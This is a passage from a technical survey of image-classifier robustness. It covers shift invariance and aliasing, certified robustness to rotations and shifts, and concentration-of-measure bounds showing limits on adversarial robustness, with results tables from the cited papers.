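| Subtract 5, set negatives to 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

Without blurring, subsampling either keeps the bright pixel or loses it completely. Blurring first makes the totals equal, in line with the sampling theorem: one can recover a signal from its samples if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Sampling too coarsely causes aliasing, in which fine detail appears as a false coarse pattern. The last row of the table shows that blurring alone isn't enough, because a nonlinear unit can make the totals differ again. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 where the table has 1, because they treat 5 as a threshold and don't subtract it.)

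Repeated subsampling makes the problem worse. InceptionResNetV2 reduces the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the argument guarantees exact invariance for only one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the label, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they moved the cropping window diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Across several versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the label changed for 5 to 14 per cent of photographs in the cropping test and 11 to 29 per cent in the black-background test. They did not search for a harmful shift in either test.

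Training already included many shifted images, produced by random cropping. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance to shifts only for pictures that resemble the training set, where photographers tend to centre their subject. In the cropping test, labels almost never changed for the photographs most similar to training images, but changed nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least similar ones.

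Average accuracy can hide these changes, because some shifts correct an error while others cause one. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) found only a minor drop in the accuracy of convolutional networks and vision transformers for shifts of up to 16 pixels. It concluded that both were robust to shifts, but this does not show that individual labels stayed the same.

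### Repairs

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) places a blurring filter before each subsampling step, which is easy to add to existing designs. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines this by adapting the filter to the content at each position. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with the original fixed filter and found only a small gain on ImageNet. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15 per cent of labels for shrunken photographs on a black background. A network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as one with subsampling, but that design needs too much computation for large images.

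Adaptive sampling, from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), keeps every second value, at either the odd or the even positions, depending on which set has the larger norm. In the example above, it keeps the bright pixel wherever it is. The selected positions shift with the image, so the result is exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts that wrap around, with pixels that leave one side returning on the other. This guarantee does not cover half-pixel shifts.

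*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also modifies the nonlinear units, which the blurring method leaves unchanged. Its network raises the resolution before each nonlinear unit, and afterwards removes the high frequencies the unit added and returns to the original resolution.

Vision transformers have a similar problem. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a vector. With patches of that size, this subsamples the image by a factor of 16 in one step, and a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applied adaptive sampling and the alias-free method to XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. The table gives ImageNet results for the larger of the paper's two model sizes, using shifts that wrap around. The last two columns give accuracy under the worst shift.

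| Version | Accuracy | Same label after a random whole-pixel shift | Same label after a random half-pixel shift | Worst whole-pixel shift, up to 6 pixels | Worst shift in half-pixel steps, up to 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

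The alias-free version lost almost no accuracy but took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original and 98 for adaptive sampling. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of the extra time to repeatedly changing the resolution.

### Shifts as a camera makes them

When a camera turns slightly, content leaves the frame on one side and new content enters on the other. No filter can make a network ignore the new content completely. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) imitated this camera movement by shifting a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. It tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many kept their label under every allowed shift.

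| Model | Accuracy | Label survives 1-pixel shifts | Label survives 9-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 89.5% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were both trained on very large image collections, but only DINOv2 was clearly more stable than ResNet-50. A random one-pixel shift changed 2.4 per cent of DINOv2's labels and 5.5 per cent of ResNet-50's. The accuracy figure for OpenCLIP comes from a different, nearest-neighbour classifier.

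The abstract of *Lost in Translation* gives a higher figure of about 40 per cent for one-pixel shifts. This is how often the worst shift changed which of 1,300 images from the same class was nearest to the input in the model's internal representation. It measures the stability of the representation, which can change without altering the label.

Crop selection, in the last row, is Shifman and Weiss's own fix. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the photograph, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still there, so the formula usually selects the same one. The method needs no retraining and lowered DINOv2's accuracy by less than two points.

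### Larger changes and newer models

Models in the CLIP family learn to match images with text, and classify an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 such models. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of background, then transformed the resulting 33,000 pictures. The table gives accuracy for four of the models.

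| Model | New background only | Also shifted | Also rotated | Also a new viewpoint | Also rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 46.0% | 30.1% | 21.8% | 22.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 57.6% | 57.2% | 53.1% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| SigLIP2, ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 63.9% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 65.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 39.3% |

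Shifts hardly affected average accuracy, and the stronger models lost only a few points under rotation. Viewpoint and scale remained difficult for every model. For DFN-5B, the most accurate model, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.9 to 30.4 per cent under rescaling but barely changed under a new viewpoint. Shrinking an object therefore seems to make the model rely more on the background. Some of the errors may come from unnatural details in the edited pictures.

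Rotation still changes the internal representations of large models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of original and rotated images in CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In all four, similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. A change in features doesn't necessarily change the label, but it can harm tasks that depend on position. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier used DINOv2's features to outline objects, and a score of 1 meant perfect overlap. It scored 0.762 on unaltered images and 0.760 on images shifted so that pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. After a quarter turn it scored only 0.456, even though the experimenters turned the features back before using them.

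The DINO family did better with changes of viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models identified the parts of an object from new angles. DINOv3 did best, followed by its two predecessors and then CLIP, while SigLIP2 did much worse. A model's rank on one transformation therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

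### Rotations of a pixel grid do not add up

Even the finest grid search leaves the angles between grid points untested. A guarantee has to cover every angle in the range, which requires knowing exactly how the software rotates an image.

For each pixel of the new image, the software rotates its position back into the original and takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. In bilinear interpolation, an original pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from that position has weight

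max(0, 1 − a) × max(0, 1 − b).

Two rotations by 45 degrees can produce a different image from one rotation by 90 degrees. For example, a black image might have one white pixel of value 1, one step to the right of the centre. A rotation by 90 degrees moves it exactly onto the pixel one step above the centre, which gets the value 1. A rotation by 45 degrees spreads it over three pixels, with values of 0.21, 0.59 and 0.21. Rotating that blurred image by another 45 degrees gives the pixel above the centre a value of only 0.38.

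### Smoothing over angles

This matters for certificates based on random noise. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many randomly rotated copies of an image instead of copies with pixel noise. If rotations combined exactly, an adversary who turned the image by β degrees would only shift the centre of the distribution of angles by β, and the additive smoothing theorem would apply to the angle. If the angles had a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the label won 90 per cent of the votes, the label would then be safe for rotations of up to 10 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 12.8 degrees.

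Because each rotation interpolates pixel values, rotated copies of an already rotated image differ from copies of the original rotated by the same total angle. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error and treat it as a pixel perturbation that the base classifier must also withstand. They offer a heuristic guarantee, one for the image distribution, and one for each individual image. For the individual guarantee, they either bound the error statistically or work out which original images could have produced the rotated one.

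Some transformations, such as Gaussian blur, avoid the problem because applying two in a row is equivalent to applying one stronger one, at least before pixel effects. *TSS* (2020) matches the random transformation to the kind of change it certifies, so it uses random blurring to protect against blur. According to *GSmooth* (2022), both smoothing methods work only for fairly simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties.

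### Bounding every pixel

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, certifies the network itself, whereas smoothing certifies only a majority vote. DeepG encloses every rotated version of an image between simple bounds (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026, *Certified geometric robustness*).

Consider the white pixel again and let the angle θ run from 0 to 10 degrees. The value at its original position is cos θ × (1 − sin θ), which falls from 1 to 0.81. One could simply record that it lies between 0.81 and 1. DeepG instead uses two sloping lines, such as

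1 − 0.0186θ ≤ pixel value ≤ 1.0025 − 0.0186θ.

At any given angle, these lines leave an uncertainty of 0.0025, compared with 0.19 for the plain interval. They also link the pixels' values. As the white pixel fades, the one above it brightens from 0 to 0.16. Plain intervals would allow the white pixel to be 1 while the one above it is 0.16, a combination that no rotation produces.

For a real image, DeepG finds the lower line for each pixel in three steps and the upper line in the same way:

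1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles, and find the line that lies below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
2. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Check the gap at closely spaced angles, and lower the line enough to cover everything between them. If the gap changes by at most 0.02 per degree and the checks are 0.1 degrees apart, an unchecked gap can be at most 0.001 smaller than the nearest checked one.

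A verification program then propagates the bounds through the network layer by layer. If they show that every other class must score below the correct one, the program certifies the label for the whole interval. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the bounds enclose more images than the transformation can produce, so the program may fail to certify a label that never changes. Splitting a wide range into short intervals and certifying each one reduces this problem.

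### Certified ranges

Super-DeepG, the new method in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaces DeepG's iterative calculations with formulas that a graphics card can apply to all pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time per image from 2,390 seconds to 1.9 seconds with no loss of certified accuracy, although DeepG ran on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. The next table shows the share of test images that Super-DeepG certified as correctly labelled over the whole range.

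| Images and range | Images tested | Correct when unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotations up to 30° either way | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Digits, shifts up to 1 pixel | 100 | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations up to 10° | 100 | 74% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations up to 10°, network trained for certification | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| TinyImageNet, rotations up to 5°, network trained for certification | 10,000 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

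The sloping lines make a large difference. On the first CIFAR-10 network, a method that used plain intervals instead certified at most 23 per cent of images, even when it split the range of angles into pieces two millionths of a degree wide.

Certificates still cover much less than searches suggest is safe. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten transformations, and it labelled 81.8 per cent of images correctly at every tested angle up to 30 degrees. The certified range is only a third as wide, although the certified networks are different and the search did not test the angles between grid points.

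Movements of a real camera are even harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies networks against changes in a camera's position and direction, using the formula that relates two views of a flat surface. In one test, a network without robustness training decided whether a runway was visible to a landing aircraft. The method certified 16 per cent of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of up to one degree.

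## A limit on every classifier: concentration in high dimensions

A certificate guarantees a minimum robustness for one classifier at one image. In 2018, several groups of researchers looked for a maximum robustness that no classifier can exceed on most images. Earlier bounds, such as those for linear and quadratic classifiers, each covered a single family. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a bound for every possible way of labelling images, using assumptions about the images rather than the classifier.

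They assume that a generator g produces each image g(z) from a latent vector z, which is a list of k numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Many neural networks that create images work this way, and the latent vector determines properties such as the lighting and the features of the objects.

### The half-space picture

An image classifier divides latent space into regions when each latent vector z is given the label of the image g(z). The first step of the proof is to estimate how many latent vectors lie near the edge of their region.

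Suppose z has label A when its first number is negative and label B otherwise. Each label covers a half-space of probability 1/2. The points within a distance t of A form a larger half-space, where the first number is below t, and its probability is Φ(t). For t = 2 this is 97.7 per cent for any k. But a typical latent vector has length about √k, so a step of length 2 is a fifth of that length when k = 100 and a fiftieth when k = 10,000. In high dimensions, a set with substantial probability lies relatively close to almost all points, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure.

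This holds for a region of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, states that if a set has probability Φ(a), the points within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t). A half-space attains this minimum. If a set has a probability of only 1 per cent, at least 99 per cent of all points lie within a distance of 4.65 from it.

Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard of unit cubes with alternating labels. Their formula implies that in 100 dimensions at least 99.4 per cent of points lie within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4.0 per cent for two half-spaces. A classifier that divides latent space into many separate regions can therefore be far more fragile than one that divides it with a single flat boundary.

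### From latent vectors to images

The bound follows in five steps:

1. Choose a class i and write the total probability of all the other classes as Φ(aᵢ).
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within t of those other classes have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t).
3. Subtract the other classes themselves. The points of class i that lie within t of another label have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).
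4. Add up these probabilities over all classes.
5. Suppose that moving the latent vector by t changes the image by at most Bt. A label change within t in latent space then means a label change within Bt in image space.

The share of images with robustness at most η is therefore at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/B) − Φ(aᵢ)].

If no class covers more than half of the images, this is at least 1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2B²)). The theorem also allows other limits on how fast the image changes, including limits that permit small jumps.

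The next table gives the minimum shares for equally common classes, calculated from the sum.

| Number of classes | Within 1 of another label | Within 2 | Distance that includes at least half of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.3% | 95.4% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 88.7% | 99.5% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 97.8% | over 99.9% | 0.20 |

More classes bring the boundary closer to a typical point, whereas in the 2016 theorem on semirandom noise they only weakened the guarantee. With two classes, a flat boundary in latent space attains the bound exactly if the generator changes the image as fast as B allows. Such a boundary can still be highly curved in image space.

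Suppose there are two equally common classes, k = 100 and B = 1, and the images are scaled so that their average length is about 10. Then at least 95.4 per cent of images change label under some perturbation of length 2, which is a fifth of the average image length. The simpler formula gives a lower bound of 83 per cent. If k is 10,000 and B is still 1, the same perturbation is only 2 per cent of the average image length. The limit on relative robustness therefore depends on B/√k, and is severe when the generator is smooth and has many latent numbers.

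A second theorem concerns perturbations that fool two classifiers at once. Suppose the classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, and each class's share plus δ is at most one half. The lower bound on the share of images for which one perturbation can change both labels is then 2δ less than the simpler formula gives for a single classifier. With ten equally common classes and 2 per cent disagreement, a perturbation of length 2 can change both labels for at least 79 per cent of images, compared with 83 per cent for a single classifier. This is one possible explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between accurate networks.

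### Perturbations on and off the generated data

The perturbed image in this proof is itself an output of the generator. Fawzi and colleagues call the size of the smallest such change that alters the label the in-distribution robustness. An ordinary adversarial perturbation can produce an image that the generator cannot, so the smallest one is never larger than the in-distribution robustness and may be much smaller.

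A classifier can avoid most of this extra weakness. Any classifier can be modified to replace its input with the nearest generated image before assigning a label. If an adversary moves a generated image x to x′, the modified classifier labels x*, the generated image nearest to x′. Because x is also a generated image, x* is at least as close to x′ as x is, so the distance from x to x* is at most twice the distance from x to x′. If the label changes, x and x* have different labels, so the distance between them is at least the in-distribution robustness of x. The adversary must therefore have moved x by at least half that robustness.

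The new classifier is just as accurate on generated images, so the general limits on the two kinds of robustness differ by at most a factor of two. Finding the nearest generated image may be difficult in practice.

### The bound beside measured robustness

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with k = 100 on SVHN's house numbers and on CIFAR-10, and used DeepFool to measure the robustness of several networks. At least a quarter of the images have a robustness at or below each figure in the table. The figures are distances, given as a percentage of the average length of a latent vector or an image.

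| Images and classifier | Test error | Latent space | Generated images only | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, limit for every classifier | | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit for every classifier | | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
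| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In latent space, the networks' robustness is within a factor of about two to six of the limit. In image space, the ordinary Wide ResNet could in principle be 500 times as robust to arbitrary perturbations before it reached the limit, and the adversarially trained one 50 times as robust.

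Part of the gap may come from the bound, which uses the generator's fastest rate of change even where the image changes slowly. The bound is also an estimate, because the researchers searched for that fastest rate by taking gradient steps from 100 latent vectors. But DeepFool tends to overestimate distances, so the true gap could be wider than the table shows.

The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on robustness, but these networks are far below it. It does not explain why the ordinary Wide ResNet is about thirty times as fragile off the generated data as on it, even though another classifier could reduce that factor to two.

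### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with a known data distribution. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell them apart. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

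An isoperimetric inequality again explains this. For a given error rate μ, the arrangement that keeps errors furthest from a typical point is a single cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. In d dimensions, the average distance to such a cap is about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

With d = 500, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.10 at an error rate of 1 per cent, and at most 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all had average distances close to the maximum for their error rates. On this task, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

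The limit for the spheres applies only to networks that make some errors, whereas in the generator theorem even a perfectly accurate classifier must have label changes near most images. One of the three designs, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training points. With a million training points, its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes, although its estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion.

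*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a different method can solve the task robustly. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times its radius apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. Linking all points less than about 1.5 apart therefore joins the inner points into one connected group and leaves the outer points isolated. A small perturbation does not change these links.

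### Cubes and other concentrated spaces

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images occupy a cube and not a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for classes whose probability density in the cube is nowhere more than U times that of the uniform distribution. If the classifier gives a class's label to at most half of the cube, the share of that class's images that are misclassified or lie within an l2 distance ε of another label is at least

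1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For uniform noise, U = 1, and the share at ε = 1 is 99.97 per cent in any dimension. Real images are far from uniform. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the theorem gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 15. Even a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.8 has U = 1/0.8³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹⁸, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it until ε reaches 10.4. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to each image first, which makes U finite but can leave it very large.

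Shafahi and colleagues also argue that high dimension alone does not cause fragility. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the image's Euclidean norm and the best possible robustness both grow by a factor of b. In their experiments, ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on enlarged digits, but the robustness of adversarially trained networks grew as predicted. CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile than networks for enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions, which they attribute to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. They call it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the metric.

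Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalised the argument to every concentrated distribution. Suppose that, for every set with probability at least one half, all but a share α of the inputs lie within a distance b of the set, and that a classifier's error rate exceeds α. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs further than b from every error would have probability at least one half, so all but a share α of the inputs would lie within b of them. Since the error rate exceeds α, these would include some error, which is a contradiction. Applying the assumption again, to the set of inputs within b of an error, shows that all but a share α of the inputs lie within 2b of an error.

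The limit applies to inputs made of independent values, with distance measured by the number of values changed. If each input has 10,000 values and the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, changing at most 304 values is enough to cause an error on 99 per cent of inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an adversary can find such changes in polynomial time. This case does not describe photographs, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

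| Result | Assumed inputs | Assumption about the classifier | What lies near most inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Outputs of a smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors | No label covers more than half of the images, for the simple form | A different label |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Some errors on the sphere | An error |
| Shafahi and colleagues | A cube, with limited density | The class's label covers at most half of the cube | A different label, unless the image is already misclassified |
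| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | An error rate above a threshold | An error |

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the same kind of inequality, this time for rotations in high-dimensional space, to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof does not directly cover trained networks, because their weights are not random.

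### Human vision as a counterexample

The generator theorem covers every labelling of images, including a person's. People seem to give most photographs the same label after a tiny change. If that is right, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of latent dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues draw this conclusion, though they acknowledge a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues on adversarial examples that also fool people. They see no contradiction for generators with k = 100 latent dimensions, because the bounds are still large. They also point out that the theorem limits the length of a perturbation, not its visibility.

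One way to avoid this bound is to use a separate generator for each class, so that two classes can lie far apart with no smooth path of generated images between them. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends the bound to this case, but its upper limit on robustness applies only to classifiers with at least a given error rate. The limit depends mainly on the size of the perturbation relative to the fastest rate of change of any generator.

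An imperfect generator is a smaller problem for the theorem. If moving images an average distance of δ can turn the generated distribution into the real one, the bound on average robustness rises by only δ, under a mild condition on the generator's smoothness. But the generator must still be both smooth and a good match for the real distribution, and human vision gives a reason to doubt that such a generator exists in high dimensions.

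### Measuring concentration in real images

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether handwritten digits are as concentrated as points on a sphere. They chose a half-space that contained 1 per cent of the digits and faced a direction in which digits vary greatly. The average distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A digit classifier could therefore be about five times as robust at a similar error rate. A half-space facing a direction of low variance contained only 0.01 per cent of the digits, yet its average distance was 0.084. The orientation of the errors mattered far more than their number, which is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries.

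Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method that searches for a region containing a required share of the images but within the adversary's reach of as few others as possible. If a classifier made all its errors in that region, an adversary could cause it to misclassify only those few other images. The researchers restrict the region to simple shapes, such as everything outside a set of boxes, so that results from a sample also hold for new images. In most settings, the best trained models fell far short of this theoretical optimum.

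*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) widened the gap between the limit set by concentration and the robustness of actual networks. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the earlier method had found a region that left 18.1 per cent of images open to attack. The 2021 paper used a half-space as the region, which lowered the figure to 6.3 per cent. The most robust networks in the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues fail on 32.2 per cent of images for changes of the same size. The 2021 paper concludes that concentration is not an important factor in the fragility of existing classifiers on these benchmarks.

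These estimates show only that a suitable error region exists. A classifier with that error region would have to be right everywhere else, and nobody knows whether a network could learn it from data. Nobody can choose where a real network makes its errors, either. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore requires the images in the error region to have labels about as ambiguous as those of the images that leading networks misclassify. This requirement lowered the estimated limit on CIFAR-10 in every setting, whereas concentration alone had allowed robustness of up to 90 per cent. Some of the apparent room for improvement may therefore be out of reach because of the labels as well as the geometry of the images.

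### The unavoidable cost of an attack

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study how much accuracy any learning method must lose to an adversary when there are two classes. Their ordinary excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, both measured without an attack. Their adversarial excess risk is the classifier's error rate under attack minus the same best rate without an attack. Their boundary susceptibility is the probability that the pointwise robustness, the distance to the nearest label change, is at most the attack radius ε.

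For every classifier and every distribution, the adversarial excess risk is at least half the sum of the ordinary excess risk and the susceptibility, and at most the full sum. If the ordinary excess risk is 1 per cent and the susceptibility is 10 per cent, the adversarial excess risk is between 5.5 and 11 per cent. These bounds hold because the adversary can always cause an error at points where a label change is within reach, while the best classifier would be wrong there at most half the time. At all other points, the attack does not add to the risk.

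A classifier can reduce susceptibility by ignoring small regions of the rarer label, but it then mislabels the images in them. If it keeps those regions, their boundaries expose nearby images to attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that this dilemma has an unavoidable cost for some distributions, even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. Its size depends on two numbers. The smoothness β describes how gradually the probability of a label changes along its roughest direction, and a higher margin exponent α means that this probability is less often close to one half. When αβ is below 1, the worst-case cost grows as

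ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the cost is proportional to ε^0.75, so an attack radius 16 times smaller makes the cost only 8 times smaller. When αβ is above 1, the cost is proportional to ε.

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. In a one-dimensional example with the same β and α, n training points and an attack radius of 1/√n, the lowest achievable adversarial excess risk falls as n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best possible rate for ordinary excess risk, the adversarial excess risk falls only as n^(−1/3). With a million training points, this makes the adversarial excess risk about 1.8 times larger, ignoring constants.

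These proofs assume that inputs fill the whole cube, with a density between two fixed positive bounds. Photographs do not fill the cube. The paper's only test on real data uses three measurements of cell nuclei per patient. The results therefore show that some distributions limit the robustness of every classifier, but they do not estimate that limit for any image collection.

The unavoidable susceptibility doesn't have to be large, either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lange and Vasilyan for a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm learns a classifier almost as accurate as the best linear one, with susceptibility at most a constant times the attack radius ε, plus a chosen tolerance. For two equally common classes of Gaussian inputs, the isoperimetric inequality makes a susceptibility of about 0.8ε unavoidable when ε is small,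 so only the constant and the tolerance can be improved.
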